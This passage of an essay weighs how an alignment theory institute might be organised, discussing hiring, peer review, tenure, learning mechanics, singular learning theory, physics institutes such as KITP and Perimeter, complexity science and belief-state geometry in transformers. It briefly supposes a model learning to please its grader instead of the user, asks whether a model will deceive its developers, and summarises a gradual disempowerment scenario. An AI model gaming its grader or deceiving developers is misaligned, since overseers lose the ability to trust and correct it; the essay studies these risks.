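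*There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, supports neither adopting a paradigm early nor deliberately avoiding one. The writer calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic but thinks that philosophy offers no shortcut, and that the best way to speed up research is the obvious one, to build and test more models. This is good advice for learning mechanics but harder to follow in agent foundations, where researchers often don't know what observation would count as a test.

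An institute cannot create a paradigm by choosing one, but it can require researchers to state what would show that they are wrong. Pfeffer's minimum and Greenspan's mosaic are compatible here, because researchers can share rules for deciding when a claim has failed without sharing a theory. A founder who wants several schools of thought should therefore put more effort into these rules than into a mission statement that every school can sign.

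### Who can judge a hire

A physics department can ask any of its members to examine a candidate on the core of the subject. At an institute for alignment theory, a specialist in learning mechanics might not be able to tell whether a new definition of agency is deep or empty, and an agent foundations researcher might think that experiments on small networks miss the point.

The institute can ask outside mathematicians to check whether a candidate's proofs are correct and difficult, and outside engineers to check her code. But only people in or near her own line of work can say whether the problem she chose is important, and they have an interest in saying it is.

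Averaging their opinions makes this worse. Suppose four reviewers score one candidate 9, 9, 2 and 2 out of ten, and all give another a 6. The second candidate has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, although no reviewer is enthusiastic about her. When the reviewers come from different schools, split scores will be common, and a committee that ranks candidates by average will tend to hire people no school objects to.

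An institute could instead let a senior researcher appoint someone over colleagues' objections, provided the post comes out of the researcher's own budget. But Pfeffer's evidence suggests that in fields with little agreement, people already favour those they know. The rule therefore needs safeguards, such as a ban on appointing one's own former students and a public record of how earlier choices turned out.

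### Whether peer review works

Pfeffer quotes a journal editor's estimate that two reviewers' recommendations on the same paper correlate at only about 0.25 at most major social science journals. More reviewers help, but slowly. If r is the correlation between two reviewers, the average score of k reviewers should correlate with the average of another k, drawn from the same pool, at about

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

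With r at 0.25, three reviewers give a correlation of 0.5, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. Many lines of alignment theory have too few researchers to supply nine independent reviewers. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Members of one school do not, so a panel drawn from a single school could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong.

Peer review can therefore help an institute catch errors and incompetence, but it should not decide which school gets the money. Open criticism can make up for some of what formal review cannot do. In Demski's experience at MIRI, secretive research lacked the feedback that public research gets, and he thinks this slowed it down considerably. He has since held some of his research calls in public. An institute could do the same and pay critics from other schools to attend, since few people will study a rival's definitions carefully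 unpaid.

### Whether tenure locks in one school

Researchers need long appointments if their work takes decades to prove relevant, but such appointments are risky when nobody knows which school of thought is right. An institute that appoints ten people aged about forty to permanent posts in its first three years may have no vacancy for twenty-five years. If seven of the ten share an approach and all ten vote on new appointments, that approach could dominate the institute long after researchers elsewhere have abandoned it.

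But tenure also protects researchers with minority views. If the members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team had held permanent posts, they could have continued when their sponsors lost confidence. An institute without tenure can lose a whole school of thought in one budget decision, and if that school later proves right, its members may already have left research.

A joint post solves part of this problem, because the researcher keeps her university salary if the institute changes direction. But researchers whose work falls between departments, such as those who study definitions of trust between programs, may not get a joint post. The institute would have to fund secure posts for them itself, and it should limit how many of these go to any one school of thought.

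### Whether one director's taste should decide

A committee drawn from rival schools may agree only on compromises. A director can back an unfashionable idea within a week, and MIRI's team would probably not have existed without people willing to back such ideas. But when those same people stopped believing in the work, the team lost its institutional home. An institute built on one person's taste is also vulnerable if that person leaves, and departments with little agreement change heads more often than others.

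The person who can start research at an institute need not also have the power to stop it. A director could have money for new groups and complete freedom in choosing them, while ending an established group would require an outside review and two years' notice on full pay, similar to the wind-down support at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. A notice period would have cost MIRI money that its leaders wanted for policy work, a serious loss if they were right about how little time was left. Before appointing anyone, a founder has to decide how much delay to accept, because a director who has lost faith in a group will want to end it sooner than the notice period allows.

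## The case for theoretical physics, and the institutes built for it

Physicists showed the most agreement in the surveys, so a founder's job would be easier if alignment theory resembled physics. An appointments committee could test candidates on a shared core of knowledge, and measurements would settle most disputes. Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for the resemblance. In April 2026, the fourteen researchers argued that a physics of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics", is already taking shape.

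In their analogy, training moves a network's weights through the space of possible settings much as forces move a body through ordinary space, and the loss corresponds to potential energy. Such analogies are easy to draw and prove little. Their better evidence is that methods physicists use on complicated systems have begun to work on networks.

### Five methods borrowed from physics

The first three columns of this table follow the comparison that Simon and colleagues make, and the last gives a gap that they acknowledge.

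| Method | Example in physics | Example in deep learning | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a simple case exactly | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom | Networks without nonlinear steps | A general solvable case that is nonlinear in both the data and the weights |
| Take a limit | A gas with infinitely many particles | A network of infinite width or depth | Agreement on which limit of depth matters |
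| Find simple laws by measurement | The laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm | Scaling laws | A way to predict the numbers in the laws |
| Study the settings separately | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether a flow is turbulent | Rules for the learning rate, batch size and width | A full account of the training methods that companies use |
| Look for behaviour that many systems share | Different materials that behave alike near a critical point | Different networks that form similar representations | An agreed measure of similarity |

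The details matter in the limit of infinite width, where the choice of scaling determines whether a network learns features. Many neurons contribute to a wide network's output, so a theorist has to scale their contributions down to keep the total finite. If she divides by the square root of the width, each weight hardly moves during training, but the tiny changes add up and the network still fits the data. Theorists call such a network "lazy". Its mathematics is simple, but its internal representations barely change, so it learns no new features. If she divides by the width itself, the weights have to move further and the network learns features.

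Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to the lazy case. The insecure-code experiment also used fine-tuning. If the approximation held there, alignment theorists could try to calculate from the original model and the new examples how far the model's answers to unrelated questions would shift. However, the evidence does not come from that experiment, and the approximation may fail for a change as broad as the one Betley and colleagues saw.

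One of the measured laws concerns the learning rate. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a parabola with curvature c, and a weight is at distance x from the bottom. One training step with learning rate η moves it to

(1 − ηc) · x

If c is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots to a point further away on the other side, and the error grows. When researchers trained ordinary networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature rose until it was close to 2/η and then stayed there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would settle near 200. Theorists later worked out why training does not fail at this point. The oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature. Equations based on this idea now follow the path of realistic networks closely, though mainly when training uses the whole data set at each step, which is not how companies train large models.

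Scaling laws are at an earlier stage. Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them, and deep learning theorists still have no comparable explanation for these laws. They know that loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, but they cannot reliably predict the exponent from the data set and the architecture.

If large networks generally end up similar internally, a theorist without access to a closed frontier model could study an open-weight one and expect much of the explanation to hold for both. Some evidence suggests they do. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. But Simon and colleagues note recent work in which the apparent convergence depends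 heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and they list the question among their open problems.

### A network that a theorist can solve by hand

The best example of a solvable case is a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, found formulas for how such a network learns. The network can compute only what a single layer could, so engineers have no use for it. But its output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, which makes its training nonlinear.

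A small data set is enough to show what happens. It extends an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018). The network receives the name of one of four living things (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and has to give its properties. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each also has a property of its own: canaries fly, salmon swim, oaks have bark and roses have petals.

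A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties exactly into four patterns, each with a strength s that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The pattern that all four items share has a strength of √7, about 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of √3, about 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

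Let a be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and ends at s, and in between it obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate and t counts passes through the data. Learning is slow at first because a is small, since each layer can learn only through the other and both are still weak. It speeds up in the middle and slows again as a approaches s. If a starts at a₀, the network has learned half of the pattern after

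t = (τ / 2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a learning rate of 0.01, τ is 100 passes. If a₀ is 0.001, the two times are:

- animals against plants: 100 / (2 × 1.73) × ln(1,731) ≈ 215 passes
- canary against salmon: 100 / 2 × ln(999) ≈ 345 passes

The network therefore learns the stronger pattern first. After 215 passes it has learned half of the distinction between animals and plants but only 7% of the distinction between canary and salmon. A theorist can also work out which mistakes it will make at that point. Its output for "can fly" is 0.40 for the canary, where the right answer is 1, and 0.33 for the salmon, where the right answer is 0. The two outputs are close because the network has barely begun to tell the animals apart. Saxe and colleagues connect this to child development. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and they can firmly believe false things during the plateaus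 in between.

The order comes from the network's depth. A one-layer network with the same learning rate is halfway to learning each pattern after about 69 passes, whether the pattern is strong or weak.

Saxe and colleagues also used a symmetry to find a conserved quantity, a standard method in physics. Doubling the weight in one layer of their network and halving the weight in the other leaves the output unchanged. In mechanics, Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry of this kind to a conserved quantity. For example, it links the conservation of energy to the fact that physical laws stay the same over time. In the network, the conserved quantity is the difference between the squares of the two weights. Other researchers later found similar quantities in nonlinear networks, though real training conserves them only approximately because it uses finite steps and random batches.

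These formulas assume uncorrelated inputs, very small learning steps and specially chosen starting weights. In simulations, they were still a reasonable guide for networks with small random starting weights and for a nonlinear network on the same 32-item task. Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

The example shows what a successful theory of training would give alignment researchers, though it doesn't show that a language model acquires goals in this way. Suppose the training data contained a strong pattern, "do what the grader likes", and a weaker one, "do what the user asked even when the grader wouldn't notice". With a theory as good as the one for canaries and salmon, a developer could calculate when the model would learn each pattern and what it would get wrong in the meantime.

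### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theorists also expect networks to learn in stages, but for a different reason. They compare a network's change from one solution to another with a phase transition, such as the melting of ice. Ice and liquid water each have a free energy, and the form with the lower one is stable. Warming ice from −10°C to −1°C changes little, but above 0°C liquid water has the lower free energy, so the whole block eventually melts.

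In their version, the number of training examples n plays the part of temperature, and the cost n·ℓ + λ·log n plays the part of free energy. Suppose a simple solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, and a local learning coefficient lower by 10. The costs are equal when

0.01 · n = 10 · ln n

which happens at about n = 9,100. The change around that point is abrupt, because the odds between the two solutions depend exponentially on the difference in cost. With 8,000 examples, the odds are about 19,000 to one in favour of the simple solution. With 10,000 they are about 2,700 to one in favour of the accurate one. If the two solutions differed in how safely they behaved, tests at 8,000 examples would give almost no warning of the behaviour at 10,000.

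Simon and colleagues think this community shares their goal but uses different tools, and they expect both groups to gain from sharing those tools. The two accounts are easy to confuse because both describe learning in stages. In the linear network, the stages follow one another as training continues on the same data. In singular learning theory, they depend on the amount of data, and the theorem is about Bayesian inference, not real training. A researcher who sees a real network improve suddenly can't tell from the jump alone which account is right.

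### Where the likeness to physics runs out

Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for their theory: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Predictive" means that simple, repeatable experiments must support every major claim. "Humble" means that theorists must state where the theory stops working, as physicists do when they teach Newton's laws along with the speeds at which they fail.

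They apply this standard to one of their own assumptions. Many theorists believe that a real network is a rough, finite approximation to an infinitely large one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves money but generally makes a network worse. Showing that finite size brings a general benefit, available in no other way, would refute the belief. They also list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within a decade, including how to predict the exponents in scaling laws. An institute's reviewers could use such a list to check, after five years, which problems its researchers had solved.

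The theory is weakest on the questions that matter most in alignment. Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics, a biology of internal mechanisms, which is interpretability, and a psychology of capabilities, personality and goals. They cite the insecure-code experiment as an example of the psychology. They place the physics farthest from the psychology and expect the biology to connect the two. Someone who wants to know whether a model will deceive its developers would therefore need both the biology and the psychology, neither of them mature, before the physics could help.

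Learning mechanics also deals in averages, which are little help with rare failures, but other areas of physics can handle rare events. Nuclear engineers, for example, routinely calculate the tiny chance that a neutron will get through thick shielding. ARC's attempt to estimate the probability of rare outputs is closer to this kind of physics than learning mechanics is.

The training data pose another difficulty. A physicist can describe a gas with a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. A language model learns from human writing on a vast range of subjects, and any theory of its goals has to identify which features of that text matter. Simon and colleagues accept that they need a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and hope that a few statistics of the data will be enough. This may well be true for loss, but it is harder to believe for personality, given how much the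 implied intent seemed to matter in the insecure-code experiment.

### Replies to the sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible, because able people have searched for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the large, successful networks most in need of explanation are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience have joined the search. The first two points are persuasive, since researchers described the behaviour at the limit of 2/η only in 2021 and had a good account of it within a few years. Simon and colleagues add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This is a fair defence of the field's record, but a theory that takes decades would come too late if alignment has to be solved in the next few years.

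Other sceptics say that we can't learn anything about a large language model from the networks theorists understand, because those networks are far too simple. Proponents reply that theories of small parts of the system are already useful. Engineers use scaling laws to divide a budget between data and model size, and they use theory to choose learning rates. Theoretical methods can also trace a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Most of these successes help companies train better models. Only the last clearly helps researchers find out why a model behaves as it does, so a founder who cares about alignment should not count every success of learning mechanics as a success for safety.

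A newer objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people working with AI will make the breakthroughs, at least for a time. That forecast could soon look wrong, but their other reply doesn't depend on a forecast. They argue that unless people are willing to let AI systems police themselves, people need a theory they can understand in order to check those systems. Similarly, they argue that regulation is hard to write for a technology nobody can describe clearly.

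The comparison with physics therefore fits the theory of training well, looks promising for singular learning theory, and fits the study of goals poorly. An institute modelled on those in physics would have to be judged mainly by what it could do for the first two areas.

### The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics

Researchers in this area already use the physicists' institutions. Simon and colleagues name recurring events at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado and the Les Houches school in the French Alps. They also name an institute for AI and fundamental physics funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and a collaboration on the physics of learning funded by the Simons Foundation. Their paper began at a retreat funded by the AI company Imbue.

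The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) is the purest example of an institute built around visitors. Four physics professors at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed it to the National Science Foundation, which initially granted it $1 million a year (KITP, 2020). It opened in 1979 and took its present name after a gift from the businessman Fred Kavli in 2001.

KITP has only five permanent members, all professors in the university's physics department. In 2025 it held 13 programmes and 10 conferences and received about 1,500 visitors, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Most programmes last between one and four months, and participants usually stay for at least three weeks. A board of 17 scientists from around the world helps the institute's leaders choose the subjects. The permanent members therefore don't have to be experts in everything the institute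 does, and a subject can come and go without anyone gaining or losing a job.

The operating budget for 2024–25 was $6.15 million. The NSF supplied $3.9 million, three private foundations $2.1 million, and other donors $150,000. Programmes, conferences and support staff cost $4.8 million, postdoctoral researchers $1 million, and six-month visits by graduate students $250,000. The published breakdown does not include salaries for the permanent members, who are university professors in endowed chairs. A founder without a university's support would therefore need a larger budget to copy the arrangement.

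The NSF award's description on HigherGov, a database of US government spending, puts a typical year at 24,000 visitor-days, or about 66 visitors on an average day. If that figure still holds, programmes and conferences cost about $200 per visitor per day. This is cheaper than most research spending because someone else pays the visitors' salaries.

The evidence that the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) improves physics is weaker than its reputation suggests. An encyclopedia article, *Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics*, reports that a 2007 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ranked it first for research impact among US research organisations outside biomedicine. The ranking is old and hard to interpret, because the institute's visitors bring their ideas and reputations with them. KITP also reports that programme participants form an average of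 two new collaborations each, but does not say how many they would have formed at home.

### The Perimeter Institute

The Perimeter Institute in Waterloo, Ontario, has a much larger resident staff. Mike Lazaridis, who made his fortune from the BlackBerry phone, founded it to take risks in physics that universities might avoid. It celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2025.

Perimeter Institute had 27 research faculty in nine areas of physics in 2024/25, according to its *research community and partnerships*. Another 20 researchers held joint posts with seven Canadian universities. The institute received 397 scientific visitors, which is not directly comparable with KITP's figure because KITP's includes people who came only for a conference. Forty-eight eminent physicists hold renewable three-year visiting chairs while keeping their permanent jobs elsewhere, and 101 scientists at Canadian universities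 have a standing invitation to come at any time. The institute's one-year master's course, run with the University of Waterloo, supported 25 students that year.

| | KITP | Perimeter Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | NSF and three private foundations | Governments of Canada and Ontario, private donors |
| Operating costs | US$6.15 million in 2024–25 | C$24.9 million in the eight months to March 2025 |
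| Permanent research staff | 5 | 27 |
| Tie to universities | All permanent members are professors at one university | 20 more researchers hold joint posts with seven universities |

At the same rate, a full year at Perimeter would cost about C$37 million. Just over half of the spending went to research. According to Perimeter Institute, it received more than C$13.7 million in government grants and C$8.6 million in private gifts and research grants in those eight months. The federal government has promised C$34 million over five years, and Ontario has promised C$36 million over three. An endowment gives Perimeter some protection if either government cuts its funding.

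Public money also shapes what the institute does. The institute spent C$3.2 million on outreach to schools and the public, more than the C$2.1 million it spent on training researchers, although the anniversary raised outreach spending. A government that funded an alignment institute might want something similar, such as courses for officials.

Perimeter Institute judges its own performance largely by targets. Its *2025 annual report* (2025) counts 450 projects and publications, for example, and one target is the number of papers with 500 or more citations. A founder should give little weight to an institute's assessment of itself. Citations at least come from outsiders, but they take years to accumulate, so this measure would be of little use to reviewers in an alignment institute's first decade.

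### The Institute for Advanced Study

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, is the oldest of the three and the least hybrid. The department store owner Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded it in 1930, and income from its endowment has given it unusual independence. It has no formal tie to Princeton University and awards no degrees. Its small permanent faculty, which once included Albert Einstein, has no teaching duties. Younger scholars come as visiting members, often for a year or two. The institute covers mathematics, history and social science as well as physics, and has no laboratories.

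Its best-known critic was the physicist Richard Feynman, who explained in his 1985 memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, why he would never accept a post of this kind. He thought that people who had nothing to do but think would feel guilty when no ideas came, and would get fewer ideas without students to question them or contact with experimenters. His argument identifies a real risk for agent foundations, whose researchers have the fewest experiments to test their ideas against, although it is one man's opinion and many people have done excellent work at the institute. Such an institute would suit these researchers by offering security and time, but it might also let them go a long way in the wrong direction.

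### Why a visit is worth paying for

All three institutes spend their money mainly on people and their meetings. They need offices, blackboards, ordinary computers and somewhere for visitors to sleep. KITP opened a purpose-built residence for visitors in 2017 and is now putting up a second building with more than $70 million from donors. Other organisations pay for the expensive equipment. Perimeter's partners include the underground laboratory SNOLAB, the particle accelerator centre TRIUMF and the radio telescope CHORD. Its theorists have recently studied dark energy using evidence from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which an outside collaboration runs.

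KITP gives an example of what a long visit can achieve. In the 1960s, particle physicists tried to work out the possible results of particle collisions from a few general principles, such as causality. They largely gave up this "bootstrap" when a better theory of the strong nuclear force arrived. Mathematically minded theorists later revived it, but theorists who interpret experimental data took little interest. In 2025 both groups attended a 14-week programme called *What is Particle Theory?*, where a talk on the bootstrap persuaded some participants that it could help in the search for new particles. Nathaniel Craig, a permanent member of KITP, began to work on it after a long conversation with a visiting graduate student who had heard the same talk. The story is plausible because the two groups, which rarely read each other's papers, had weeks to talk, although institutes do choose their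 best stories to tell.

Alignment theory has many such divisions, so it could benefit from the same approach. A two-month programme could bring together people who study phase transitions in singular learning theory, people who solve linear networks, and interpretability researchers who have seen sudden changes in real models. They could also test many of their ideas before the visit ended, which few physicists can do. For urgent subjects, KITP accepts proposals at any time for workshops of one to three weeks, and holds them within six months.

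KITP's existing work is not a complete substitute for a new institute. None of its 13 programmes in 2024–25 was about machine learning, although Fatih Dinç, a postdoctoral researcher there, worked with colleagues on how certain neural networks acquire memories through abrupt transitions. Theorists of deep learning have to compete for a place with astronomers, biologists and every other kind of physicist, so they can expect only an occasional programme there.

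KITP would be harder to copy than its small budget suggests. Its visitors come from physics departments around the world, which keep paying them while they are away. Many alignment theorists have no such employer. Three weeks of free accommodation would not have replaced a salary for someone in Abram Demski's position in 2024. The field is also so small that a single programme could include everyone working on several lines of theory, and by the third year the organisers might be inviting the same people back to discuss the same questions. An alignment institute would need a higher ratio of residents to visitors than KITP has, and would have to draw many of its visitors from mathematics, physics and computer science.

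### When companies own the experiments

A theoretical physics institute can do without a laboratory because experimenters elsewhere want theorists to use their results. Public funders pay for the large machines, partly to test theories, and the teams that run them build their reputations by publishing. A theorist in Waterloo can therefore learn of an unexpected measurement in the same week as a theorist at the laboratory that made it. Rival teams also often measure the same quantity in different ways.

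For frontier models, this arrangement breaks down before a theorist asks for access, because she may not know what there is to explain. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, many of them at OpenAI, published their scaling laws in 2020, and outside theorists have been trying to explain them since. A company that found an equally striking regularity today would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders would then work on the puzzles companies chose to release, which might not be the ones that matter for safety.

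An alignment theorist also can't count on anyone to run the experiment that would test her idea. Governments paid for the collider at CERN largely so that physicists could look for particles such as the Higgs boson. Testing a theory of how goals form might require repeating a large reinforcement learning run with one thing changed, which would be very expensive for a company and wouldn't produce anything it could sell.

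Company researchers could still visit, as experimentalists do. Experimentalists make up only 18% of participants in KITP's programmes, because they cannot leave their laboratories for long, but 35% at its four-day conferences. Confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle than time. KITP records nearly every talk and usually puts it online within two hours. It will cut unpublished slides or confidential remarks if the speaker asks, which would help company researchers give talks. But they would still have to be careful about what they said during the weeks of informal conversation that make a programme worthwhile.

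Perimeter avoids some of this through written agreements that let employees of quantum computing companies work beside its researchers in a joint laboratory at the institute. An alignment institute could invite AI companies to send people on the same terms. Its own staff would stay free to publish, and it could still admit students and foreign visitors. It would gain the company employees' expertise, but not access to the companies' models or training records.

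The more reliable answer is to give the theorists experiments of their own. Every summer course in KITP's quantitative biology series includes laboratory work, and in 2024 twenty students grew and sequenced microbes, then analysed the data themselves. For learning mechanics and singular learning theory, the equivalent is a shared computing cluster that visitors can use. Its engineers would have to stay while the theorists came and went, so they would probably be among the first permanent appointments, although physics institutes of this kind wouldn't normally start by hiring engineers.

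## The case for complexity science, and the Santa Fe Institute

Complexity scientists study systems with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour needs a description of its own. In a flock of starlings, each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. These rules describe single birds, but predicting how the flock will get around a tower requires a description of the whole flock. People who place alignment theory in this field think that, similarly, even a complete physics of training would not explain an AI model's goals, because the goals belong to a higher level of description.

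Complexity scientists also characteristically apply models from one discipline to another. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield took the mathematics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with others, and applied it to a network of simple neurons. The network could recall a whole memory from a fragment of it. Neural network research has therefore already benefited from this method.

### Whether researchers can explain a model part by part

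Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that two familiar scientific methods don't suit AI safety. Researchers can't divide the problem into pieces and solve each separately, because the pieces affect each other too much. They also can't rely on averages, as they would for a gas, because the pieces are too organised. Hendrycks and Woodside applied this argument to research groups and companies as well as to AI systems. For example, a careful safety culture might prevent many accidents even though nobody could say which ones.

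The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) also makes this argument, warning that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. For example, widening a road to relieve congestion may attract so many new drivers that the road is soon as full as before. The warning is sound, but it doesn't tell a theorist what to work on. Economies, cities and the weather are all complex in this sense, but scientists predict some of them much better than others.

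Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should put less money into explaining models neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit, and should plan on the assumption that this approach won't work. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind would fit in a paragraph. If such a short explanation existed, they reason, it might be possible to build a far smaller model that did the same job. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

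They recommend starting with large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they study pressure systems instead of molecules. In representation engineering, their preferred method, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised.

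Their point about rare cases also counts against their method, since a pattern across many neurons is a compressed description too. The argument from size works only if one explanation has to cover everything a model does. An engineer investigating why a bridge cracked doesn't need an account of every bolt, and a safety researcher may need only the part of the explanation that concerns deception. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives.

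Complexity science also contains a more pessimistic argument. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running it. If a model's behaviour were irreducible in every respect that mattered, ARC's search for estimates that beat sampling would fail. But a process can be predictable in outline even when its details are not. Nobody can follow each molecule in a tyre, yet a cheap gauge measures the pressure. Theorists would have to find out which questions about a model can likewise be answered without following every detail.

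### Emergence in language models

Complexity scientists call a property emergent when it belongs to the whole system and has laws of its own. Many AI researchers instead use the word for an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), all of the Santa Fe Institute, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They note that some of the jumps disappear when researchers measure success on a continuous scale. Steady improvement can look like a jump when only completely correct answers count. For example, if a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, and p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the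 share of completely correct answers rises from 6% to 24% to 66%.

Krakauer and colleagues hold that a claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-graining, a shorter description in new variables that still predicts what the system will do. To claim emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to find such variables inside the network and show that they explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

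They also distinguish two sources of complicated behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many similar parts follow simple rules, as in a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes its structure from a complicated environment, as brains and economies do. Language models belong to the second kind, because training adjusts every weight separately to fit a huge body of text. A surprising ability may just reflect something in that text, so tests of behaviour alone cannot establish emergence.

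Krakauer and colleagues discuss, among other examples, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which looks like a compact model of the game. A later study described the same network as a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive but incomplete.

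This is awkward for anyone who wants to study alignment from the top down. If a network were only a vast collection of rules of thumb, it would have no simpler level for theorists to work at. So by the field's own standard, researchers have to test the claim that alignment belongs to complexity science on each model.

### Systems of people and AI

The comparison with complexity science is easier to defend when there are many AI systems. Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which began in 2022, at Charles University in Prague. The group studies interactions among AI systems, people and institutions, including cases where an agent consists of smaller agents, such as a company made up of departments and employees.

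*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control without any single AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could slowly stop responding to what people want, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. A theory of one network's training would not capture this process.

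The scenario is hard to test because nobody can rerun an economy, and it lies partly outside alignment theory. An institute studying it would need economists and political scientists, whom physics institutes and machine learning laboratories don't normally hire.

### A belief as a point in a triangle

The most precise results in this area come from computational mechanics. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics to predict a shape that should appear inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They then trained a transformer and looked for the shape.

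Their simplest data came from an imaginary machine with three hidden states, one for each of the letters A, B and C. At each step, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in its state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then prints one letter, with an 85% chance of printing its current state's letter and a 7.5% chance of printing each of the others. An observer sees only the letters and has to work out which state the machine is probably in.

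The observer's belief is a list of three probabilities, written η. When the letter x appears, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) · 1)

Here T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to state j. The denominator is the sum of the entries of η T(x), so the new probabilities sum to 1.

Before seeing any letters, the observer gives each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, multiplying by T(A) gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to 0.333. Dividing by that total gives 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Further letters change the belief in the same way:

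| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three numbers always add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. At the centre the observer considers all three states equally likely, and at each corner the observer is certain of one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. A second letter produces copies of those copies, and if this continues the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

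Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations at each position, to predict the next letter. The training data did not include the hidden states. They then used linear regression to estimate each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 activations plus a constant. A plot of these estimates showed the fractal.

Regression on 64 numbers can produce patterns by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each set of activations was paired with the wrong belief, the plot shrank to a blob at the centre.

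With this machine, however, the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so the network might have been tracking only those probabilities, which it was trained to predict. A different process made it possible to distinguish the two explanations. It prints two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit forecasts poorly (0.31). For this process, the belief was readable only from all the layers together.

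A network that predicts perfectly has to keep this information somewhere, so finding it is less surprising than it first seems. It is more surprising that training arranged the information so simply, as a linear representation. That arrangement was not inevitable, because a hand-built transformer solves the same binary task without representing the beliefs linearly.

### From small networks to language models

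Nobody can write down the hidden states of natural language. A theory that worked only for artificial machines with three to five states would be of little use in alignment. Later researchers have tried to extend the theory in several directions.

Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking every combination would take 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The network's activations settled into about 11 dimensions, although it had room for many more. When the team added noise that linked the observer's beliefs about the five processes, the network still began with the smaller representation, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate. If the noise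 was strong enough, the representation later expanded.

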